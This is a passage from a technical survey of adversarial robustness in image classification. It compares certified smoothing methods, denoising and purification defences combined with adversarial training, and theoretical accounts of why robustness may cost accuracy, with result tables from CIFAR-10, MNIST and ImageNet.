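The certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 points above the previous best. Standard accuracy fell by about 6 points, from 88.6% to 82.8%, and the loss grows quickly with more noise. The zeros appear because the number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is only about 0.9993, which caps the radius at 3.2σ, or 0.8 when σ is 0.25.

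Some of the improvement comes from BEiT having trained on more images than earlier certified classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on that dataset alone reached 55.7% at radius 0.5, compared with 63.0% for one pretrained on a larger collection. Further training on denoised images made the gap much smaller, raising the results to 63.8% and 65.5%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also trains the classifier to cope with the denoiser's mistakes.

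Diffusion models also make better denoisers because they train on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser only on noise with σ = 0.5 and tested it on CIFAR-10 at that level. A classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of the denoised images, compared with 72.3% when the denoiser had trained on the full range of noise.

A single denoising pass worked better than the usual series of steps. One pass gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture. Repeated steps add fresh noise and sharp details that weren't in the original, which can turn the picture into a different object. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also finds that the randomness of extra steps lowers accuracy on unmodified images. In Carlini's tests, a sampler that adds no fresh noise did beat the single pass, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with σ = 1.0 from 50.8% to 54.0%, but it had to run the diffusion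 model 35 times per copy.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) replaces the denoiser and classifier with one network. The network first learns to produce similar internal features for copies of the same image at neighbouring noise levels, and then learns the labels. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed classifier to set the noise level σ separately for each image. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii.

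*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) provides a guarantee without noise or a cleaning step. It uses a network of up to 2 billion weights whose output never moves further than its input does. If such a network separates two classes by the sign of a single score, and the score is 0.7, no change to the input smaller than 0.7 can flip the label. Computing this certificate takes one pass through the network, and the certificate has no chance of error.

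The next table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. For Cohen, Carlini and Lei, each radius uses the noise level that suits it best.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
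| Hu and colleagues | – | 22.4% | – | – |

None of the newer methods in the table beats Carlini's 2022 result at radius 0.5 or 1.0. Lei and colleagues report beating Carlini's method at every radius, but they compared against their own rerun of it with a smaller classifier, which reached only 61.0% at radius 0.5. Compared with Carlini's original figures, their lead at radii 1.5 and 2.0 is 2 to 3 points, which is within the sampling error of tests on 500 and 1,000 images. Their clearer advantage is speed. A smaller version of their network certifies an image in 6 seconds with 10,000 copies, compared with almost 4 minutes for their rerun of Carlini's method.

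Sun and colleagues improve on an earlier method that also varies the noise. But in their own ImageNet tests, Carlini's method with the noise fixed at σ = 0.5 scored higher than theirs at every radius up to 1.5. Their method scored higher only at 2.0, a radius that the fixed-noise method cannot certify.

Lin and colleagues report much higher figures on CIFAR-10, with 81.1% at radius 0.5 and 0.7 seconds per image, but the 81.1% is not a guarantee in the sense used here. They run the classifier on the original image, approximate it nearby with a linear function, and use that to estimate how noise would affect its output. Their statistical bound covers the error from sampling this approximation, but not the difference between the approximation and the real network. That difference seems to be large. Smoothing a classifier trained without noise gave a certified accuracy at radius 0 of 8.4% with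 real noisy copies, compared with 85.4% with the approximation.

### What the guarantee does not cover

A certificate is a claim that the label will stay the same, which doesn't help if the label is already wrong. The claim itself can also be wrong by chance. With an error limit of 0.1% per image, up to about 10 certificates in 10,000 could be wrong on average.

Certification is slow because it needs so many copies. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image. Predicting without a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100, they took 0.15 seconds per image, but the system abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also cause abstentions within the certified radius by pushing the vote so close to a tie that a small sample cannot settle it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes replacing full certificates with substitutes that need less computation.

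The guaranteed radii are also small. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel value from black to full brightness, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each. An ImageNet classifier typically receives 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 values. Changing all of them by 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget, moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, twelve times the radius of 0.5. A radius of 0.5 protects against ℓ∞ changes of only about 0.33/255, a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

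Adding more noise is not a practical solution. Certifying a radius of 6.1 with 100,000 copies would require a σ of at least 1.6 even if every copy received the same label, and σ = 1.0 already reduces standard accuracy to 60%. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74. Sun and colleagues certify 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75, while the best adversarially trained network keeps 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

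*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how other kinds of noise can certify regions of other shapes. But the problem with ℓ∞ may be fundamental. Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Blum and colleagues argue that random smoothing may be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images.

Rotating a photograph or changing its lighting can also move it far outside any of these radii without changing what it shows. Such changes need their own certificates, which *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) tries to provide.

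### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The fairest comparison with adversarial training is on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5, which both approaches can handle. The best network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 87.3% under AutoAttack, while Carlini's fine-tuned system has a certified accuracy of 65.5%. The first figure is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, while the second is a lower bound for Carlini's system, apart from a small chance of error, and a better proof could raise it. The adversarially trained network's true advantage is therefore at most about 22 points and could be much smaller.

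Reconstruction defences tested only against attacks, such as DiffPure, have no guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy, so better attacks could reduce it further.

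## Does combining reconstruction with adversarial training help?

The best-supported gain from combining adversarial training with reconstruction comes from using reconstruction only to pretrain a vision transformer, which adds about 2 to 4 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet. Although the two defences fail in different ways, putting a cleaning network in front of an adversarially trained classifier has added nothing or made it much less robust when the attack targets the whole system.

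Researchers have tried four combinations:

- A cleaning network in front of an adversarially trained classifier.
- A cleaning network trained on attacks against the whole system, with the classifier fixed.
- A cleaning network and a classifier trained together.
- Reconstruction as an extra training task for the classifier, with no cleaning step at test time.

In the formulas below, f is the classifier, and g is the cleaning network with weights φ.

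### A cleaner in front of a robust classifier

The defender trains the classifier f with the usual min-max objective and separately trains the cleaner g to turn noisy or attacked images back into the originals. Neither training loop includes attacks on f(g(x)), the combined system that the defender will use.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested an adversarially trained classifier combined with PixelDefend, which replaces an image with a more probable one nearby. They report in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the combination was no more robust than the adversarially trained classifier alone.

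An adversarially trained classifier still has adversarial examples, and reconstruction helps only if it repairs them. An attacker who knows the reconstruction method can look for examples that it leaves unchanged. These may be common, because an attack on a robust classifier sometimes makes the image really look like another class, and PixelDefend can assign such an image a high probability.

The cleaner can also make things worse. PixelDefend may move a pixel by up to ε after the attacker has moved it by ε. With ε = 8/255, the classifier can then receive an image that differs from the original by 16/255, although it trained on changes of at most 8/255.

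Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, found that cleaners can seriously reduce robustness. They put several in front of adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifiers and attacked each cleaner and classifier together on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. NRP is another denoising network, and JATP is their own design. The first two columns of figures are for a classifier trained with PGD, and the last is for one trained with TRADES.

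| Cleaner | Standard accuracy | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.38% | 43.29% | 44.10% |
| APE-GAN's generator | 82.54% | 27.35% | 16.35% |
| Guided denoiser | 82.64% | 7.86% | 17.36% |
| NRP | 82.43% | 13.71% | 18.51% |
| JATP | 83.65% | 41.65% | 43.25% |

The three older cleaners barely change standard accuracy, so a test on ordinary images would not reveal the damage. In one comparison, the attacked images had an average ℓ1 distance of 7.5 from the originals, and cleaning increased it to 18.7. The changes were therefore much larger than those the classifier had been trained on.

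### Training the cleaner against attacks on the whole system

Most cleaners trained on attacked images use attacks made against the classifier alone. One example is the adversarial noise removing network in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021). A second network is trained to identify which attack produced an image from the encoder's code, and the encoder is trained to prevent this. The code should then keep what the images have in common and lose the traces of each attack.

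Under an AutoAttack that did not account for the cleaner, the system misclassified 39% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 54% for an adversarially trained classifier. But under white-box PGD through both the cleaner and the classifier, the system misclassified 58.5% of MNIST digits in one setting and 99.95% in another. Under BPDA, it misclassified about 61% of CIFAR-10 images.

In *Reconstructive Training for Real-World Robustness in Image Classification*, Patrick, Geyer and colleagues also train an autoencoder on pairs of original and attacked images. Their loss adds the error of a frozen ImageNet classifier to the pixel error, but they don't attack the autoencoder during training either.

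Li, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, instead apply adversarial training to the cleaner:

min over φ of E[ max over δ of L(f(g(x + δ)), y) + λ · D(g(x), x) ]

The first term is the classifier's loss on cleaned attacked images. The second, D, measures how much the cleaner alters unmodified images. For each batch, the training loop works as follows:

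1. Run PGD through the cleaner and the classifier together to find δ.
2. Compute both terms of the loss.
3. Update the cleaner's weights and leave the classifier's unchanged.

Li and colleagues used a small autoencoder for MNIST and a U-Net for CIFAR-10, each in front of an ordinary classifier. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 images under white-box PGD, with perturbation budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They used BPDA to attack Defense-GAN.

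| Defence | MNIST, standard | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.6% | 1.6% | 89.2% | 10.4% |
| Guided denoiser | 98.3% | 1.3% | 83.3% | 9.7% |
| Defense-GAN | 92.2% | 44.0% | – | – |
| Adversarially trained cleaner | 99.1% | 94.8% | 63.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 99.5% | 97.2% | 71.1% | 48.2% |

Attacking the whole system during training makes a large difference, as the comparison with the guided denoiser shows. But adversarially training the classifier itself worked better on every measure. The CIFAR-10 figures under PGD are probably too high, because this ten-step attack left even the undefended classifier with 10.4% accuracy.

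The fixed classifier's standard accuracy also fell, from 89.2% to 63.5%. An ordinary classifier remains as sensitive to small changes as before, so the cleaner in effect has to do the robust recognition itself, producing images that the classifier will label correctly whatever the attacker does.

The JATP cleaner of Zhou and colleagues also trains on whole-system attacks, but its fixed classifier is already robust. Its loss is

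L = L_cls(x\*) + α · (1 − p_y) · ‖ h(g(x\*)) − h(g(x)) ‖² + β · ‖ g(x\*) − x ‖₂

Here h returns the classifier's values at an internal layer, and x\* is the attacked image that changes these values the most. Choosing x\* without the label is meant to prevent label leaking. The first term is a classification loss. The middle term keeps the internal values for the original and attacked images close, and counts for more when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability p_y. The last term is the pixel error. For each batch, the loop finds x\*, computes these terms and updates only the cleaner.

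JATP avoids nearly all the harm that the older cleaners do, but accuracy under AutoAttack is still lower with it (43.25%) than with no cleaner (44.10%). It also didn't improve robustness on three other adversarially trained classifiers, where it raised standard accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points but lowered accuracy under PGD by 1.6 to 1.8 points.

### Fine-tuning a purifier on a weak attack

The highest robust accuracy reported for any of these combinations comes from Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*. Their system adds random noise to an image, blanks out a quarter of its patches and uses a GAN to fill them in. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. They fine-tune the GAN on FGSM images x′ and keep the classifier frozen:

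L = L_GAN(x′) + ‖ g(t(x′)) − x′ ‖₁ + λ · L(f(g(t(x′))), y)

The function t adds the noise and the blank patches, and L_GAN comes from a discriminator. The pixel term, as the paper writes it, compares the GAN's output with the attacked image instead of the original, so only the classification term, which has a weight of 0.1, directly trains the GAN to remove the attack.

On 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, fine-tuning raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.57% to 72.85%. Lin and colleagues averaged gradients over the random draws, but they don't describe a test with exact gradients through the GAN. Their smaller experiments used BPDA with the identity function, the approximation that made DiffPure look much more robust than it is. A GAN of this kind is differentiable and runs in a single pass, so an exact-gradient test should be much easier than it was for DiffPure. Without such a test, the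 72.85% result is not good evidence that AToP beats adversarial training.

The benefit of fine-tuning is more credible than the 72.85% figure. With a ResNet-18, fine-tuning improved accuracy under every attack tried. It also raised standard accuracy from 84.2% to 90.0%, which does not depend on how strong the attacks were.

Lin and colleagues also put the fine-tuned GAN in front of an adversarially trained classifier. They report higher robust accuracy and lower standard accuracy than with an ordinary classifier. This is compatible with the PixelDefend result because that result came from comparing the combination with the adversarially trained classifier alone.

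### Training both parts together

Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018), in *Fortified Networks*, put small denoising autoencoders between the classifier's layers. They argue that natural images form a simpler surface in the network's internal values than in pixel space, so an autoencoder can more easily notice and correct a departure from it. For each batch, they attack the whole network and then update all the weights to reduce

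L = L_cls(x) + L_cls(x̃) + λ₁ Σ ‖ A_k(h_k + n) − h_k ‖² + λ₂ Σ ‖ A_k(h̃_k + n) − h_k ‖²

Here x̃ is the attacked image, n is random noise, and A_k is the autoencoder after layer k. Its input is h_k for the original image and h̃_k for the attacked one. In both sums, the target is the value for the original image.

Adding the autoencoders to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 from 97.0% to 98.1% on MNIST and from 77.9% to 79.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Lamb and colleagues report that the method has improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

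Their CIFAR-10 results are much weaker evidence. They trained and tested with the same FGSM attack, and accuracy rose from 79.3% to 81.8% at ε = 0.03. At ε = 0.3, adversarial training alone still scored 79.6%. Perturbations that large are enough to ruin most photographs, so the networks had probably learned to recognise the FGSM pattern, as in label leaking.

Small changes to the baseline can also improve accuracy more than the autoencoders do. On MNIST, a different activation function raised accuracy under FGSM to 99.2% with ordinary adversarial training, compared with 98.0% for the best fortified network.

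Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of JATP together with its classifier. When they then moved the cleaner to three other adversarially trained classifiers, accuracy under PGD stayed within 0.8 points of the accuracy without a cleaner.

Joint training can fail badly if the attack used in training is too weak against the whole system. Thermometer encoding, which is not a reconstruction defence, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones and so has no useful gradient. Its designers trained a classifier on encoded images using an approximate attack, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced this to 30% with BPDA, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. They attribute the failure to training against a weak attack, which left the classifier vulnerable to a stronger one. A cleaner with unusable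 gradients would pose the same problem.

### Reconstruction as an extra training task

A defence can also use reconstruction only during training, to shape what the classifier learns. The final system is then an ordinary network, so an evaluator doesn't need to attack it through a step that cleans the input.

Chen and Lee, in *Towards Fast and Robust Adversarial Training for Image Classification* (2020), attach a second network that tries to rebuild the original image from the classifier's output for an attacked one. The two networks train together on

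L = L_rec(x̂, x) + λ · L_cls(x̂, y)

where x̂ is the attacked image, L_rec is the reconstruction error and λ is 0.05 for CIFAR-10. For each batch, they generate x̂ with a stronger variant of FGSM and update both networks. They also use label smoothing, which asks the classifier for slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. This leaves room in the output for other information, such as which classes the image resembles.

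| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Stronger PGD, 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 87.05% | 62.22% | 40.21% |
| Reconstruction | 90.05% | 41.20% | 0.07% |
| Both | 88.01% | 65.36% | 46.06% |

The stronger attack adjusts its step size as it runs. Reconstruction by itself gives no real robustness, although the 20-step attack made it appear robust. The combination gains almost 6 points over adversarial training alone, but this may not hold under AutoAttack, which Chen and Lee did not run. Their combined network also kept some accuracy under PGD with changes of more than 200/255, which is a sign of gradient masking. They found that repeated restarts would eventually reduce this accuracy to zero. Without label smoothing, the combined network's accuracy under the stronger attack was only 31.43%, so the gain does not come from reconstruction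 alone.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, use reconstruction before adversarial training. They divide an image into patches, hide 75% of them and attack the rest. An encoder turns the visible patches into a code z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the unmodified image from it:

min over weights of [ max over δ of ‖ dec(z) − x ‖² + λ · I(x + δ, z) ]

The attack δ is a single step that makes the reconstruction worse. The last term, which has a very small weight, penalises the mutual information I, a measure of how much information the code contains about the attacked input. If the code contains less information but still allows a good reconstruction, it should leave out the attack and keep the picture. One version of this argument assumes that the attack is independent of the image, which is untrue of ordinary attacks because the attacker computes them from the image.

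After 800 epochs, Xu and colleagues discard the decoder, add a classification layer to the encoder and train the result adversarially. They tested each part of the method on ImageNet with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. All networks in this table had 100 epochs of adversarial training with one-step attacks.

| Pretraining | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.02% | 31.40% |
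| Ordinary classification | 67.04% | 33.70% |
| Rebuilding masked images | 69.98% | 35.64% |
| MIMIR | 71.02% | 37.22% |

Most of the gain comes from pretraining and ordinary masked reconstruction. Attacking the visible patches and penalising mutual information together add another 1.6 points. Using a stronger attack during the later adversarial training and 300 epochs instead of 100 adds much more, bringing robust accuracy to 46.10%.

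With the same adversarial training, an earlier pretraining recipe reached 44.04% on ViT-S. On the larger ViT-B, MIMIR reached 54.28% and the earlier recipe 50.30%, and MIMIR's standard accuracy was about 2 points higher. The robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack on 5,000 images, so they are the most reliable evidence here that reconstruction can improve adversarial training.

The benefit does not clearly extend to other designs. MIMIR scored 48.76% on ConvNeXt-T, compared with 48.60% for earlier methods, and 59.68% on Swin-L, compared with 59.56%. The Swin-L comparison slightly understates MIMIR's benefit because MIMIR used 100 epochs of adversarial training, while the earlier method used 300.

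On CIFAR-10, MIMIR raised the robust accuracy of ViT-S from 26.17% to 53.18%. But the comparison network had no pretraining, and transformers are hard to train from scratch on small datasets. Convolutional networks also reach far higher robust accuracy with generated images.

### Can a trained cleaner protect other classifiers?

A separate cleaner would still be useful if a defender could train it once and reuse it. Li and colleagues tested this on MNIST with white-box attacks on each new pair of cleaner and classifier. Their autoencoder gave 94.8% accuracy under PGD with the classifier used in training, 88% to 91% with three other convolutional classifiers, and 71.8% with a fully connected network. Training the autoencoder with three classifiers at once raised the last figure to 85.4%. They did not test reuse on CIFAR-10. The JATP cleaner transfers between CIFAR-10 classifiers, but those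 classifiers are already robust without it.

An adversarially trained cleaner can also depend on the attack used in training. When Lin and colleagues blanked out patches without adding random noise, their FGSM-trained GAN kept 92.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 36.7% under 20-step PGD. With noise, the figures were 89.8% and 84.6%. The noise may help, but weak gradients in these tests could make the gap between the two attacks look smaller than it is.

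Diffusion models have been more robust than single-pass cleaners, so the obvious next step is to train one in this way. Lin and colleagues tried it with FGSM, but generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 144 minutes, compared with 62 seconds for the GAN. Training on many-step attacks through the whole system would take far longer.

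## Why would robustness cost accuracy?

PGD training lowered the standard accuracy of Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network by about 8 points. Explanations of this loss make three different claims:

- For some kinds of data, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.
- Natural images are data of this kind.
- Present training methods and limited data waste accuracy that a robust classifier could keep.

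Robustness provably reduces accuracy on some kinds of data. Nobody has shown that this is true of natural images at the usual perturbation budgets, and the evidence on them is mixed. The explanation that the loss of accuracy comes from training methods and limited data has the most experimental support.

### Data for which the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which robustness always costs accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one strong feature and many weak ones, here 10,000:

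- The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.03 · y and variance 1.

A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 · y and a standard deviation of 0.01. That mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average's sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore does best by relying on the weak features.

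Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. This is small compared with the normal spread of a weak feature, but it can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 · y to −0.03 · y. Their average is then centred three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

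No classifier can have both the 99.87% accuracy and the robustness. The difficulty arises with inputs whose strong feature indicates +1 while their weak features look like those of class −1. Without an attack, such an input comes from class −1 and is among the 5% of examples whose strong feature is wrong. If there is an attack, it comes from class +1, where the strong feature is right in 95% of examples. The inputs look the same in both cases, so the classifier has to give them the same label.

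A classifier with a standard accuracy of 99% misclassifies 1% of examples, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts that occur naturally. Under attack, it follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of the 95% of cases where that feature is right, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. Tsipras and colleagues proved more generally that a classifier with a standard accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At a standard accuracy of 96%, the limit is 76%.

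More training data would not help, because the conflict is a property of the distribution. Even the classifier with the lowest possible standard error is not robust. Adversarial training works here in that it finds the classifier that relies on the strong feature, but this lowers standard accuracy by almost 5 points.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real images by training linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. When they trained ordinary classifiers on the most informative pixels and gradually added weaker ones, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. These results resemble the constructed problem, but a linear classifier can only compute a weighted sum of pixels, and a deep network might find robust features that contain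 the same information.

### Fragile features in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, claim that ordinary image classifiers rely heavily on features like the weak ones above. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

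E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still tends to agree after the worst allowed change:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this second test is fragile. The average of the 10,000 weak features is an example.

To find out whether photographs contain fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled a whole training set:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as cat.
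2. Change the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat".
3. Store the changed image with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

They chose the target class either at random for each image or by a fixed rule (for example, every dog becomes a cat). The table gives accuracy on unmodified test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect.

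| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets is lower than the accuracy with random targets, but more convincing. With random targets, the changes might also have slightly altered visible features, and Gabriel Goh later found that a classifier can get a small amount of accuracy that way. With fixed targets, the visible features are paired with the wrong class. A classifier that used them to learn to label dogs as cats would get every real dog wrong, so the 43.7% must come from the small changes.

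The experiment shows that fragile features contain real information about the classes, but not that robustness has to cost accuracy. That would be true only if robust features could not supply the same information. Ilyas and colleagues describe a classification task that has fragile features but also a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier, which adversarial training finds and ordinary training does not.

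Fragile features also don't explain everything about adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues made a second training set by redrawing each image to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to, and reported that ordinary training on it gave good robust accuracy. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) re-tested this at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and found a robust accuracy of only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

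The same paper argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots of one particular network and use no features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. A blind spot contains no information about the class, so removing it should not reduce accuracy.

### Natural error, boundary error and TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the conflict into a training method with an adjustable balance. They start with the robust error, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under at least one allowed change. Making no change is also allowed, so this includes every image that the classifier already gets wrong, which is its natural error. For the remaining images, the classifier is right at first but some allowed change flips the label. These images lie within ε of the decision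 boundary, and their share is the boundary error. No image can count towards both errors, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Compared with ordinary training, PGD training raised the natural error of Mądry's wide network by about 8 percentage points, from 4.8% to 12.7%, and lowered its boundary error by about 50 points, from 91.7% to 41.5%. The true boundary errors may be higher because PGD can miss adversarial examples.

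To show that natural and robust error can conflict, Zhang and colleagues divide a line into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same label has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer. The example depends on an attack that can move a point into a stripe where the other label is correct, whereas attacks on images are not supposed to change the correct label.

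Neither error has a useful gradient, because the classifier is either right or wrong on each image. Zhang and colleagues replace both errors with smooth quantities in the TRADES loss. Its first term, a classification loss, replaces the natural error. Its second term replaces the boundary error and measures how far an allowed change to the image can shift the network's predictions. To find that change, TRADES runs PGD from a point slightly away from the original image, because the second term's gradient is zero at the image itself. Carmon and colleagues later used the TRADES loss for robust self-training.

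The second term has a weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ. A larger β puts more emphasis on reducing the boundary error, even if the natural error rises. In the striped example, training leads to the accurate classifier when β is near zero and to the constant one when β is very large. The table shows the effect of β on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

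| Weight β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 20 steps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β grows, each further point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4 points and raises robust accuracy by 18, while raising it from 2 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by 3.5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 2.4. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

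The table covers one network, one dataset and one training method, so it does not show the limit for image classifiers in general. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison scores higher than every row of the table on both measures.

### How far apart are the classes?

If photographs of different classes were so similar that an attacker could turn one into another, a robust classifier would unavoidably lose some accuracy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they are that similar by finding the closest image of another class for each image, using the ℓ∞ distance with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

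| Dataset | Smallest distance between two training images | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | Attack budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every dataset, the smallest distance is more than twice the budget, and this is also true of MNIST at its usual budget of 0.3.

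Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can move an image by less than r. The classifier picks the class with the possible image nearest to the input. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between classes is 0.212, or about 54/255. An attack of 8/255 leaves an image at most 8/255 from its own class and at least 46/255 from every other, so the classifier still picks the right one.

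Yang and colleagues reply directly to Tsipras and colleagues, whose proof needs overlapping classes. In that proof, the Gaussian weak features of the two classes overlap, and a change of 0.06 makes one class look like the other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

The measurements do not fully support that conclusion. Two CIFAR-10 images are at least 54/255 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, as is easily the case for unrelated photographs. Constructing the classifier in the proof also requires every possible image of each class, and nobody has such a list. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances between collected images do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. Their result rules out one reason why robustness would have to reduce accuracy on these datasets, but it does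 not show that anyone can learn the classifier from the available images.

People are accurate and small changes to an image do not fool them, which is another argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

Distances between collected images also give no information about the images in between. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within 8/255 sometimes changed CIFAR-10 pictures enough that people no longer gave them the original label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that uncertainty about the right label limits robust accuracy. If robustness means giving the correct label to every image within the budget, no classifier can achieve it around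 an image whose neighbours have uncertain labels. A limit on robust accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce standard accuracy, but a classifier that keeps the same answer where the true class changes will get some ordinary images wrong, as in the striped example.

### Models that ignore real changes

A classifier can also be too robust. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study small changes that alter what an image shows but not the model's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. For example, a few added strokes might turn a 3 into an 8 that the model still calls a 3.

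Tramèr and colleagues found such changes for leading adversarially trained and certified models. The changes were small enough that some of the models provably could not change their labels, but people assigned the changed images to a different class. For these images, the certificate guarantees that the model gives the wrong label. The researchers also report that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make models more vulnerable to this kind of error.

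They trace the problem to features in standard datasets that predict the label but are more robust than they should be. A model can use these features to score well on both standard and robust accuracy while ignoring changes that matter to people. This weakens Yang and colleagues' case, because wide gaps between the images in a dataset let a classifier keep the same prediction across regions where the true class changes. How much this matters for photographs depends on how often a change within the usual perturbation budget alters the true class.

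### Limited data

The gap between training and test results is strong evidence that much of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 is avoidable in principle. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of unmodified training images and about 93% of attacked ones, but only 83.5% and 43.5% of the corresponding test images. The network was therefore both accurate and robust on the images it had trained on, but much less so on new ones. An ordinary network's accuracy on unmodified images fell much less, from 100% on training images to 93.8% on test images.

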